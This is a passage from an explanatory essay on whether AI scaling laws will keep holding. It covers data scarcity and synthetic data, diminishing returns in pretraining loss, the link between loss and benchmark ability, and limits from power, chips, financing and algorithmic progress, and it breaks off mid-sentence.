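A developer who runs out of human text can have a model write more, and models can write enough of it. In early 2024, according to Villalobos and colleagues, OpenAI's models were reportedly generating 100 billion words a day. That is about 36 trillion a year, close to their estimate of the number of high-quality words in Common Crawl, the archive of web pages behind most public training sets.

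A model trained on its own output can reflect the original text less accurately. Suppose a phrase appears once in every million sentences. If a model reproduces this frequency perfectly and writes a million sentences, there is a 37% chance that the phrase won't appear. A new model trained only on those sentences would have no basis for producing it. Over many generations of models, rare patterns disappear and the text becomes more uniform, which researchers call model collapse.

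This matters for scaling laws because, under the theory that models learn skills in order of frequency, large models improve by learning the rarest skills. Synthetic text would lose the very patterns that larger models are supposed to learn. Villalobos and colleagues review studies that found collapse is less severe when developers keep human text in the mixture or make the synthetic text more diverse, but some of these studies also found worse scaling on synthetic data.

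Synthetic data work much better when something other than the model can check them. A proof checker can reject a false proof and a test can reject a broken program, so the surviving examples contain information that the model didn't already have. AlphaGeometry, a system for solving geometry problems, learned entirely from synthetic examples. Epoch AI's 2025 report estimates that DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems to train its reasoning model R1, and that these led to trillions of generated tokens.

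Such training can greatly improve a model's mathematics or programming without lowering its loss on ordinary text, so its success does little to show that the pretraining law continues. The evidence for pretraining itself is weaker. The Living Library, summarizing the *AI Index Report 2026*, notes that synthetic data have not yet proved a full substitute for real data.

### Choosing better text

Better data selection can make each token more useful, and Patel and Han tried to measure how much it has contributed. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published training recipe and a public dataset. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model. The first dataset was OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last was filtered partly by a classifier that predicts which text will improve a model.

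They then trained models on different combinations of recipe and dataset, using up to 10^19 FLOP. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, because loss isn't a fair measure when the datasets differ. At 10^19 FLOP, the improvement in data from 2019 to 2025 had the same effect as using 12.0 times as much compute, and the improvement in recipes had the same effect as using 3.7 times as much. The gains were mostly independent, since the sum of the two effects explained 88% of the variation in scores. Multiplied together, the two gains amount to about a 44-fold gain over six years.

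It's less clear that this applies to the largest models, which use about 100 million times as much compute as the small runs in the experiment. Patel and Han suggest that small models need carefully chosen text because they have little capacity, whereas a large model might learn more from a bigger, messier collection. They also point out that new training recipes often matter because they make larger runs possible, which an experiment with small runs can't measure.

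Another limitation is that the experiment measures the benefit of better text only when text is plentiful. At the Chinchilla ratio, a run of 10^19 FLOP uses only about 6 billion tokens. Even the 2019 dataset is larger than that, so the models wouldn't have run short of text. When text is scarce, the improvement in quality has to outweigh the loss of data. Keeping only the best tenth of a dataset multiplies the data term by 2.3 under the corrected Chinchilla constants.

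### What a shortage does to the law

When text runs short, the simple law relating loss to compute stops holding, although the shortage doesn't contradict Hoffmann's more detailed formula. How quickly this happens depends on how fast effective data grows. Effective data is the amount of fresh human text that would be as useful as the data actually used for training.

Kim and colleagues put the growth in pretraining compute at fourfold a year. To keep loss falling at the usual rate, effective data would have to roughly double each year. If it grew by 50% a year instead, the exponent for compute would eventually fall from about 0.18 to 0.11, and a tenfold increase in compute would remove 22% of the reducible loss instead of 34%. Web text grows by only about 3% a year. If effective data grew only that fast, the exponent would drop below 0.01, and adding compute would barely reduce the loss.

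Most of the known remedies are one-time gains. The skeptic in *Will scaling work?* (Patel, 2023), an imagined debate, makes this point about a training run of 10^35 FLOP, which would need 100,000 times more data than seemed to exist. With 300 trillion effective tokens, the shortfall is closer to 2,000-fold, but the point still holds. If data use doubles every year, a fivefold saving from better training would cover a little over two years, and ten times as much data from images and video would cover a little over three. Even if both worked fully and their effects multiplied, they would last less than six years after the text ran out. To keep the exponent unchanged for longer, developers would need a source of data that keeps growing, and synthetic data is the main candidate. Dario Amodei told Patel that data probably wouldn't be a blocker, and Villalobos and colleagues cite Amodei's estimate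 of a 10% chance that a lack of data could stall scaling.

For the next order of magnitude or two, a shortage of text will probably raise the cost of progress more than it changes the slope of the trend. Developers are already paying for data they once collected for free. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书*, a Chinese report from July 2026, describes AI companies buying used books in orders of 1,000 to 1 million copies. Yao (2026), in *大模型竞争进入下半场*, reports that Snorkel AI, which sells specialist training data, is valued at more than $3.5 billion. Bryant and Liu calculate that as data become more expensive, it becomes better to train on smaller datasets for more epochs.

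Paying people to write enough new text would be far more expensive. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that 10 million people typing eight hours a day could produce 70 trillion words a year, for hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. That is nearly 90 trillion tokens, which would increase a stock of 300 trillion by less than a third in the first year. The trend requires the stock to double in that time.

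## Do steady falls in loss bring diminishing returns?

Even if developers find enough data and the loss keeps following the fitted curve, progress could still be disappointing. Each further improvement takes many times more compute than the last, and people buy models for what they can do rather than for their loss. Whether scaling is worthwhile depends on how much compute a given fall in loss requires and how much that fall adds to what a model can do.

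### What it costs to halve the loss

In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that scaling laws are evidence of poor but very predictable returns. With Kaplan's exponent of 0.05, loss is proportional to C^−0.05, where C is compute, so halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. Ord reads the same figure off a 2020 graph from Kaplan's group, where the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute grows a millionfold. If accuracy is defined as 1 divided by the loss, the compute needed grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the data as roughly the 11th, and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources needed to solve it grow as a power of what they want from it, but in practice those powers are rarely above 3.

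The millionfold figure applies to the total loss. Under the corrected Chinchilla constants, the reducible loss falls with an exponent of 0.178, so halving it takes only about 50 times the compute. Much of the flattening on Hoffmann's graph as compute grows comes from the irreducible loss, though Ord cites that flattening as a reason the Chinchilla results make the diminishing returns look worse.

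Using 50 times the compute would lower Chinchilla's loss from 1.97 to about 1.90. This change looks tiny, raising the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token from about 14% to 15%.

A change of that size can matter a lot. By Ord's figures, GPT-3 used about 70 times as much compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. On the corrected curve, each of those steps would cut the reducible loss by slightly more than half, and people could easily see the difference between one model and the next. Ord finds this unimpressive, since we would hope to see some improvement in anything after putting in 70 times the resources. But it also suggests that a small fall in loss can separate models that differ greatly in ability. (GPT-4 also had later training that the original GPT-3 lacked, so the loss deserves only part of the credit.)

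Ord criticizes the idea that a straight line on logarithmic axes is good news in itself, but he doesn't conclude that scaling was a mistake. The benefits of a better model may grow much faster than its accuracy, especially if it can eventually do a large share of human work. If revenue from each model pays for the next, developers can continue until power, chips or data run out.

The economist Scott Sumner made a simpler version of the argument in *The importance of diminishing returns* (Econlib, November 2024). He argued that someone who has absorbed ten good economics textbooks and then reads a hundred more won't know ten times as much economics, and probably not even twice as much. He quoted a Bloomberg report that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, had fallen short of the company's hopes, and that other leading developers were also seeing diminishing returns.

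Gwern Branwen replied in the comments that the returns had diminished "right from the start." Developers already knew this in detail, because they used the power laws to plan their models. The news would be a model that did worse than the laws predicted, and the rumors were too vague to show whether this had happened. Branwen listed several things that could have gone wrong:

- The training run could have failed for technical reasons.
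- The model could have learned to predict text less well than forecast.
- OpenAI could have used only about ten times GPT-4's compute, instead of the hundredfold jump between earlier generations.
- The model could have predicted text as well as forecast without doing better on benchmarks.
- It could have done better on benchmarks without users finding it more useful.

Of these, only a higher loss than forecast, after a sound training run, would count against the scaling law itself. If OpenAI had used only ten times GPT-4's compute, the law would have predicted a less impressive model.

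Branwen's standard is the right one for testing the law, and Ord's is more useful for deciding whether to pay for the next model. They don't conflict, because a developer can train a model whose loss is exactly what the law predicted and still lose a great deal of money on it.

### Small gains over long tasks

The main argument against pessimism about small gains is that they compound over long tasks, as in Interconnects' example of a task with 1,000 steps. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the model gets them all right with probability p^n. This probability is one half when n = ln 2/(−ln p), or about 0.69/(1 − p) when errors are rare.

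| Success per step | Steps it can finish half the time |
|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.9% | about 690 |
| 99.99% | about 6,900 |

A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% accuracy on single steps can do tasks ten times as long. On a test of single steps, though, the gain looks small and the score can hardly go any higher. Someone who looked only at short tests would think progress was slowing down, even if the length of feasible tasks was growing by the same factor with each such improvement.

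Akshit Sinha and colleagues tested this idea in a 2025 paper, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models the plan and all the facts needed for a long but simple task, so they only had to carry it out. Larger models completed many more steps than smaller ones, even when the smaller ones were almost perfect on a single step. But the steps weren't independent. Accuracy fell as the task went on, partly because models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. Making the models larger didn't fix this, but letting them reason before answering helped.

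A model whose error rate rises during a task may only be able to complete much shorter tasks. If the rate starts at 0.1% per step and rises by 0.1 percentage points every 100 steps, the model has an even chance of finishing a task of about 285 steps, compared with 690 if the rate stayed constant. The simple formula can also be too pessimistic, because it treats every mistake as fatal. A model that notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes can do tasks about ten times as long at the same error rate. We can learn little about either effect from the average loss on ordinary text.

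Compounding also doesn't remove the need for the large increases in compute that Ord describes. Suppose that errors per step fall in proportion to the reducible loss. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% would then make feasible tasks about ten times as long, but it would require a tenfold reduction in that loss, which takes about 400,000 times the compute under the corrected constants. The length of feasible tasks would grow as compute to the power 0.178, so doubling it would take about 50 times the compute.

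The tasks that models can complete have lengthened much faster than this. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in 2025 that the length of software tasks they can complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR measures length by how long a task takes a skilled person, not by the number of steps. At that rate, task length more than triples each year, whereas under the assumption above, a fivefold annual increase in compute would lengthen tasks by only about a third. Errors that matter for a task may therefore fall much faster than the average loss. Other improvements, such as better training after pretraining, probably also contributed to the growth in task length.

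### Predicting scores from scale

The same arithmetic was central to a dispute about whether abilities appear suddenly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues reported that language models did poorly at some tasks over a wide range of scales, then improved sharply beyond a certain size. They called these abilities emergent. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the way researchers scored the answers.

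Suppose an answer has five digits and earns credit only if all five are right. A model that gets each digit right 50% of the time scores 3%. At 80% per digit it scores 33%, and at 95% it scores 77%. The score seems to jump even though the accuracy per digit rises steadily. Schaeffer's group found that more than 92% of the reported jumps on a large collection of tests occurred under two scoring methods, neither of which gives credit for a near miss.

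This explains many jumps, but they still matter. A customer can't use an invoice total with only four of its five digits correct. It's also easier to find a smooth measure after an ability has appeared than to choose one in advance, especially for a task that combines several skills.

Researchers have since tried to predict task scores directly from the loss. A formula from Samir Gadre and colleagues (2024) gives the error rate as

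ε − k·e^(−γL)

where L is the loss, ε is the error rate of a model that predicts text very badly, and k and γ are constants. Each equal fall in loss multiplies the improvement over ε by the same factor. If one fall raises the improvement from 10 to 12 percentage points, the next fall of the same size raises it to 14.4. So in this formula the returns to lower loss increase, though they obviously can't do so forever, because the error rate can't go below zero.

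Such formulas work better for averages over many tasks than for single tasks. In 2025, Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho examined existing results and found that only 39% of cases followed a predictable trend. In the others, scores could jump, fluctuate or get worse as the loss fell. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could also change the trend completely. On a test called hindsight neglect, OpenAI's earlier models had done worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend and did far better than any of them.

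Most of this work used multiple-choice questions, which are easier to score than answers a model writes itself. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, studied written solutions to mathematics problems. They used eight sizes of Pythia model, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, with partly trained versions of each, so compute covered about five orders of magnitude. The test had 128 grade-school problems from the GSM8K dataset and 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset.

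Their measure was the pass rate at k attempts, meaning the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem is right. They fitted it with

−log(pass rate) = E₀ + C₀/C^α

where C is compute and all three constants depend on k. On the grade-school problems, the exponent α rose from 0.12 for a single attempt to about 0.38 for 10,000 attempts. E₀, the part of the error that compute can't remove, fell from about 2 to nearly zero by 100 attempts. Even a weak model sometimes finds the right answer if it has enough tries.

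The researchers tested the law's forecasts by removing the runs that used the most compute from the fit and trying to predict the largest one, which used about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. For one or 100 attempts, the forecasts became reliable only when the fit included models within about two orders of magnitude of the target, at which point the error was about 10% of the negative logarithm of the pass rate. For 10,000 attempts, the fit had to include models within about one and a half orders of magnitude. OpenAI reported forecasting GPT-4's loss over three to four orders of magnitude, so task scores seem harder to predict than loss.

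There is also reason to be cautious about the fitted limits. An E₀ of 2 means that no amount of compute could raise the pass rate on a single attempt above e^−2, or about 14%. When Schaeffer and colleagues fitted model size and training tokens separately, E₀ was 3.87, which implies a limit of only 2%. GPT-4 solved 92% of GSM8K problems in 2023, though OpenAI had included some of GSM8K's training problems in its pretraining data. So the limit, if it existed at all, applied to models trained as Pythia was, not to language models in general.

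A third version of the law replaced compute with the probability a model assigns to a correct worked solution. Its constants barely changed even when the fit included only models with 100,000 times less compute than the target. The overall forecasts were no more accurate, but the stable constants suggest that the link between predicting the right text and solving a problem stays much the same as models grow. A forecaster would still need to know how well a future model will predict those solutions, and can't get that from average loss on other text.

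### Matching abilities to loss

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of its own models, making it possible to compare loss and ability at the largest scale. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same text from OpenAI's codebase (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that developers should use loss as a common measure of progress and as one basis for shared safety standards.

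Pachocki's post matches abilities to losses of about 0.99, 0.91, below 0.8, and 0.76. At these losses, the typical probability a model gives the correct token is 37%, 40%, over 45%, and 47%. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that lower loss has accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity, and that loss has remained a useful measure while many benchmarks have become obsolete.

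However, the matching was done after the fact. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Branwen had the same difficulty in 2020 when trying to forecast beyond GPT-3. A list like Pachocki's may help people estimate what a new model can do if its loss falls between two known levels. It helps much less below the lowest loss on the list, where forecasts matter most.

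To say how much ability a given fall in loss brings, one also needs a scale for ability. No single benchmark works for long, because weak models score near zero on hard tests and strong models score near 100% on easy ones. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope a, and assumes that the model's score on the benchmark is approximately

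1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI fits all the formula's constants to the known scores at once. It can therefore compare two models that have never been run on the same benchmark, provided other models' results link the benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

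This formula partly determines the spacing of the scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 isn't necessarily the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. Stretching or compressing parts of the index could make equal falls in loss bring growing, constant or shrinking gains, without changing how the models rank. The index has also risen faster since 2024. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* links this to the arrival of reasoning models, but the essay suggests it could come from the way researchers choose benchmarks. So the index is better for ranking models than for deciding whether returns diminish.

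Model rankings alone show that loss leaves out something important. Replying to Pachocki in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve and pointed out that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later training that rewards a model for successful answers. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists Kaplan's comparisons for four OpenAI models, scored on the AECI, which appears to be Anthropic's version of the Epoch index.

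| Model | Pretraining loss | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but o3 scores 22 points higher. Epoch AI estimates that the leading models improve by 16.6 points a year, so this gap equals about 16 months of progress. Lorica attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. Three versions of Claude Sonnet also have nearly equal losses but score 130, 133 and 140.

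The table also shows that lower loss probably helped. GPT-4.5 scores 10 points higher than GPT-4o with a loss only 0.028 lower, although the two models may also differ in their later training. GPT-4.5 was the model OpenAI had called Orion, so its figures help to sort through Branwen's list. They show that it improved on GPT-4o both at predicting text and on benchmarks. But o1, which OpenAI released earlier, already had a higher index score without any improvement in loss. Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4.5's loss fell as much as a scaling law predicted, because OpenAI hasn't disclosed its compute.

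In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Vladimir Ivanov tried to separate the progress that comes from lower pretraining loss from the progress that comes from other improvements. He used 19 reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download, ranging from 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters and released between January 2025 and July 2026. He fitted a formula that predicts a model's score on the Epoch index from its pretraining loss and release date, which together explained 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year. The best downloadable models improved by 13.3 points a year, so about half of that pace (95% interval: 35% to 75%) would remain if loss stopped falling.

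This estimate is rough because it uses release date as a proxy for everything besides the loss that improved over time. If developers could no longer lower the loss, they might also put more effort into other kinds of training, or find that the other improvements depended on better pretraining. Ivanov says the result may not apply to the leading closed models. But it doesn't seem to depend on the test text. Ord had suggested that OpenAI's use of code might distort its comparison, since newer models train on more code, but Ivanov got similar results with code, web pages and other text.

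Loss can also understate a model's capability. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns zero probability to some tokens that do occur, so its loss is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable. Losses are also difficult to compare between companies because each company measures loss on its own code. For this reason, according to oaoage, Kaplan thinks only the slopes of their curves can be compared.

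### What loss leaves out

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had raised a more basic objection in 2024. They wrote that scaling laws describe only how well models predict the next word, while users care about new abilities, and no law describes when these will appear. They leaned toward the view that models mostly learn tasks represented in their training data, so more data would eventually stop helping. They thought scaling might continue for a couple more orders of magnitude, or might already be over.

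The distinction between loss and ability has held up well. According to thezvi, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so OpenAI's progress in that period came mostly from training after pretraining. A forecast of abilities based on loss alone would have missed most of that progress. But pretraining can still yield gains. Cotra and Denain find that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did before.

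*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) notes that loss still tracks how good models seem in practice, even though it doesn't measure success at any task. Raschka's explanation is that pretraining gives a model knowledge, and later training lets the model use it. If so, lower loss can be valuable even when it doesn't produce a visible new ability by itself, because the model has more knowledge that reinforcement learning can teach it to use.

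Reinforcement learning works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted in 2024 that models would improve greatly by practicing against themselves only in exceptional domains. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, from November 2026, Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly, but describe a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones.

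If they are right, the index may exaggerate how much reinforcement learning has added. Benchmarks need answers that someone can mark, so they favor the tasks that reinforcement learning improves most. Pretraining rewards better prediction of every kind of text, including essays and arguments that have no correct answer. The 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 might therefore reflect a smaller improvement in open-ended work than the 10-point gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. Comparing GPT-4.5 with o1 on open-ended work would help test this, because GPT-4.5 has the lower loss and o1 has the higher index score.

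## Can compute and better methods keep growing?

Loss can follow a scaling law only as far as someone supplies the compute, so a forecast also depends on how fast developers can enlarge their training runs. Our World in Data, using Epoch AI's database, reported in December 2026 that the compute used to train notable AI models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. (About half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so the true record may be higher.)

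At that rate, compute grows tenfold about every 1.6 years, so seven more orders of magnitude would take about 11 years, until 2037. But the latest record, GPT-6 Astra, fell short of that pace. It came out 14 months after the previous record in Epoch AI's data, xAI's Grok 4 from July 2025, which used roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. GPT-6 Astra used less than twice that much, when on trend it would have used more than five times as much.

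### Power and chips

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024) concluded that training runs of up to 2 × 10^29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. It identified power as the most likely limit, followed by chips.

| Limit | Largest run it would allow by 2030, in FLOP |
|---|---|
| Power at a single site | 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 |
| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^30 |
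| Chip production | 10^29 to 5 × 10^30 |
| Data, including images and video | 6 × 10^28 to 2 × 10^32 |
| Delays within the computer | 3 × 10^30 to 10^32 |

A training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP would be about 200 times the size of GPT-6 Astra's. On the corrected Chinchilla curve, that much extra compute would remove about 60% of the reducible loss. If training compute grows 4.3-fold a year from September 2026, runs would reach that size in the spring of 2030, so the 2024 forecast is still achievable.

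The estimate for power starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was trained on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips and needed about 27 megawatts (MW). The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as much compute. But Epoch AI expected chips to use a quarter of the energy per operation by then, lower-precision arithmetic to halve that, and runs to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would need about 200 times Llama's power, or 6 gigawatts (GW). According to Epoch AI, its later study with EPRI, an electricity research institute, put the largest runs of 2030 at 4 to 16 GW.

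Today's sites are much smaller. In November 2026 the largest AI data center, which Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, had about 1,037 MW for its computers, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The largest planned one, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, should have 2,263 MW in 2028. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the single-site record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. At that pace, the record would reach about 3.6 GW by the spring of 2028. Companies can build a working data center on empty land in under two years, so they may yet announce larger ones. Still, a 6 GW run would probably need several sites at once.

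Existing plans could keep training compute on trend for about two more years. Meta's Hyperion site should have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028, according to Epoch AI. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations per second, so at 30% of full speed the site could complete 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP in nine months. The trend reaches 1.7 × 10^28 FLOP by September 2028. But this assumes that Meta uses the whole site to train one model. If it used a third of the site, the run would be about half the size needed to stay on trend.

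Chip production is growing more slowly than training runs have. Epoch AI estimates that new computing capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest runs grew 4.3-fold a year, their share of the world's chips would have to rise 1.7-fold every year. That share has some room to rise, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of global AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. But even if the three companies took all of it, the larger share would sustain that growth for only two or three years.

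After 2030 the trend looks much harder to sustain. Chips' energy efficiency has grown about 1.28-fold a year. If compute grew 4.3-fold a year and runs stopped getting longer, the power needed for the largest run would grow about 3.4-fold a year. Starting from 6 GW in 2030, it would take less than four years to pass 477 GW, the average combined output of all US power plants in 2023. By then, training compute would be about 4.6 orders of magnitude above GPT-6 Astra's, well short of seven.

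Delays within the computer set another limit. A model learns from one batch of text at a time, and each batch has to pass through all the layers and back before the next one can start. More chips allow larger batches, but beyond a certain size, larger batches teach the model little more. Bigger training runs therefore need more steps in sequence, and each step has a minimum duration. Epoch AI estimates that this caps training compute at 3.5 to 5 orders of magnitude above GPT-6 Astra's. Engineers could raise this cap with faster connections between chips or a different way of linking them.

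### Money and time

Computation gets about 1.35 times cheaper each year, so if the compute used in the largest run grows 4.3-fold a year, its cost grows about 3.2-fold a year. By the time compute had grown by seven orders of magnitude, the cost would have risen about 360,000-fold. If the largest run costs $1 billion today, the largest run then would cost $360 trillion, roughly three times the world's current annual output. Keeping up that pace for seven orders of magnitude would take either a far larger economy or much faster progress in chips.

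Money is less of an obstacle over the next few years. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to *AI scaling*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic's expansion as a test case and concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate constraint.

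But the companies that build the data centers are running out of spare cash. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. US investment in AI data centers, hardware and networking had already reached 1.4% of GDP, twice its earlier share. Further growth therefore depends more on lenders and investors, who may want to see returns first.

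Larger projects take longer to produce returns. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning a project and deploying the resulting model. A company can rent a small number of chips almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a data center one to two years, and building an advanced chip factory four to five. Extrapolating the trend gives a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but it would arrive around 2035 if investors check the results of each stage before paying for the next.

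The estimate applies to a company's total stock of compute. For a year or two, a company can still grow its largest training run faster than that stock by devoting a larger share of it to training. Lead times can also shrink, as when xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days. Even so, Epoch AI expects compute growth to slow.

Longer training runs have also contributed to the trend, but runs can't keep getting longer. Epoch AI finds that the training time of leading language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that longer runs have provided about a third of the growth in compute since 2018. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) explains the limit. A developer who starts earlier gets more computing time before a given release date, but has to use older chips and algorithms.

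Suppose chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g. The value of a run of length T is then T·e^(−gT), which is greatest when T = 1/g. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, g is ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4 per year, and the best length is 8.6 months. At the current pace, leading runs should reach that length around 2027. If nothing replaced the growth that comes from lengthening runs, the annual increase in compute would fall from 4.3-fold to about 3.1-fold, and seven orders of magnitude would take over 14 years. Developers could compensate by using more chips at once, but that would further strain the supply of chips and power.

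*Slowdown After 2028* expects a sharper change, with training compute growing three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. It estimates that another advance like the one from the roughly six years of scaling after ChatGPT could then take 20 to 25 years. Epoch AI's 2025 report is more optimistic and considers continued exponential growth feasible to 2030. It names investor sentiment, tight regulation, and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible reasons for a slowdown.

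### Better algorithms may also need more compute

Developers can also get more from the same compute by improving their methods. If an old method needs 300 units of compute to reach some loss and a new one needs 100, the new method has a compute-equivalent gain of three. In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the total gain in language modeling from 2012 to 2023 was about 22,000-fold. Such gains could keep progress going even if compute stopped growing, provided they don't depend on more compute.

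Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the sources of this gain. They replaced the modern components of a small transformer one at a time with older versions. Most components gave less than a twofold gain. The separate gains from all the changes since the older network designs multiply to 21.7-fold, but the changes gave only 7.9-fold when combined. Improvements the group took from other studies added less than another factor of ten, so the total at small scale was under 100-fold.

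Most of the rest seems to depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, the design that transformers replaced, at several sizes and found that the transformer's scaling curve was steeper. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a reducible loss of 3.4, but 29 times as much to reach 2.5. Switching from Kaplan's rule for dividing compute to Hoffmann's also helps more at larger scales. In the group's extrapolation, these two changes account for 88% of the explained gain on a logarithmic scale.

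If the reducible loss falls as C^(−p) with the old method and C^(−q) with the new one, where C is compute and q is larger than p, then the compute-equivalent gain grows as C^(q/p − 1). Epoch AI gives the transformer's gain from these experiments as 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the gain by about 2.6. With compute growing 4.3-fold a year, the measured gain would rise 1.8-fold a year even with no new inventions. If compute only doubled each year, the gain would rise about 1.3-fold.

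This makes it easy to count the same progress twice. The scaling laws that researchers fit to transformers already include the transformer's steeper slope. The transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with compute, but switching to a transformer adds nothing if the baseline is already a transformer. Someone who adds the historical rate of algorithmic progress to a modern scaling law may be counting the transformer's advantage in both.

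Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates how much progress would remain if compute stayed constant. The results from Gundlach's group imply that efficiency rose 21,400-fold from 2017 to 2025 along the actual path of growing compute, but would have risen only 155-fold with compute fixed at 10^18 FLOP. At fixed compute, efficiency doubles about every 13 months instead of every 7, and almost all of the gain comes from the switch to transformers. Forethought also cites studies of mixture-of-experts models, in which each token uses only part of the network. These studies find that the models' advantage grows with scale and is larger than the constant factor of two that Gundlach's group assumed.

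The evidence on scale dependence is itself a long extrapolation, from LSTM runs that used less than 10^17 FLOP to about 10^23. Epoch AI calls this "heroically extrapolating," and a break in either curve would change the answer. Epoch's best guess is that efficiency improves about tenfold a year (80% range: 2-fold to 50-fold), partly because developers choose and generate better training data. Better data may explain why models improved over a recent year in which training compute barely grew, which architecture alone couldn't explain.

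Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, asks whether AI systems that do AI research could improve their own algorithms faster and faster with a fixed amount of hardware. That would be less likely if past algorithmic gains had needed growing compute. He accepts that many gains depend on scale but thinks this matters less than it seems. He argues that how much to correct for this depends on how companies measure their progress.

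In Davidson's made-up example, a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and another with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. With the 2025 algorithms, it would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the newer model, so the measured gain is 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company could test its 2026 algorithms with only 10^25 FLOP. The old algorithms might need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that result, so the gain would be 2.5-fold. The two figures are close because compute grew only threefold between the models. Scale matters much more in Gundlach's comparison with LSTMs because it covers many years of growth.

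This seems right for figures that companies calculate every year or so, but Davidson can only guess that they calculate them that way. Even in his example, five years at 3.3-fold a year give about four times the total gain of five years at 2.5-fold. The comparison also leaves out the compute that researchers need to find new methods. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pretraining, as saying that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Davidson asks companies to publish the measurements that would settle the question.

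### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

Since 2024, developers have also scaled up reinforcement learning and the amount of reasoning a model writes before each answer, which the original scaling laws did not include. When OpenAI launched its first reasoning model, o1, its graphs showed scores rising with both. Longer reasoning takes more compute every time someone uses the model.

Scores from reinforcement learning don't seem to follow the same kind of law as pretraining loss. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri and colleagues, fits an S-shaped curve:

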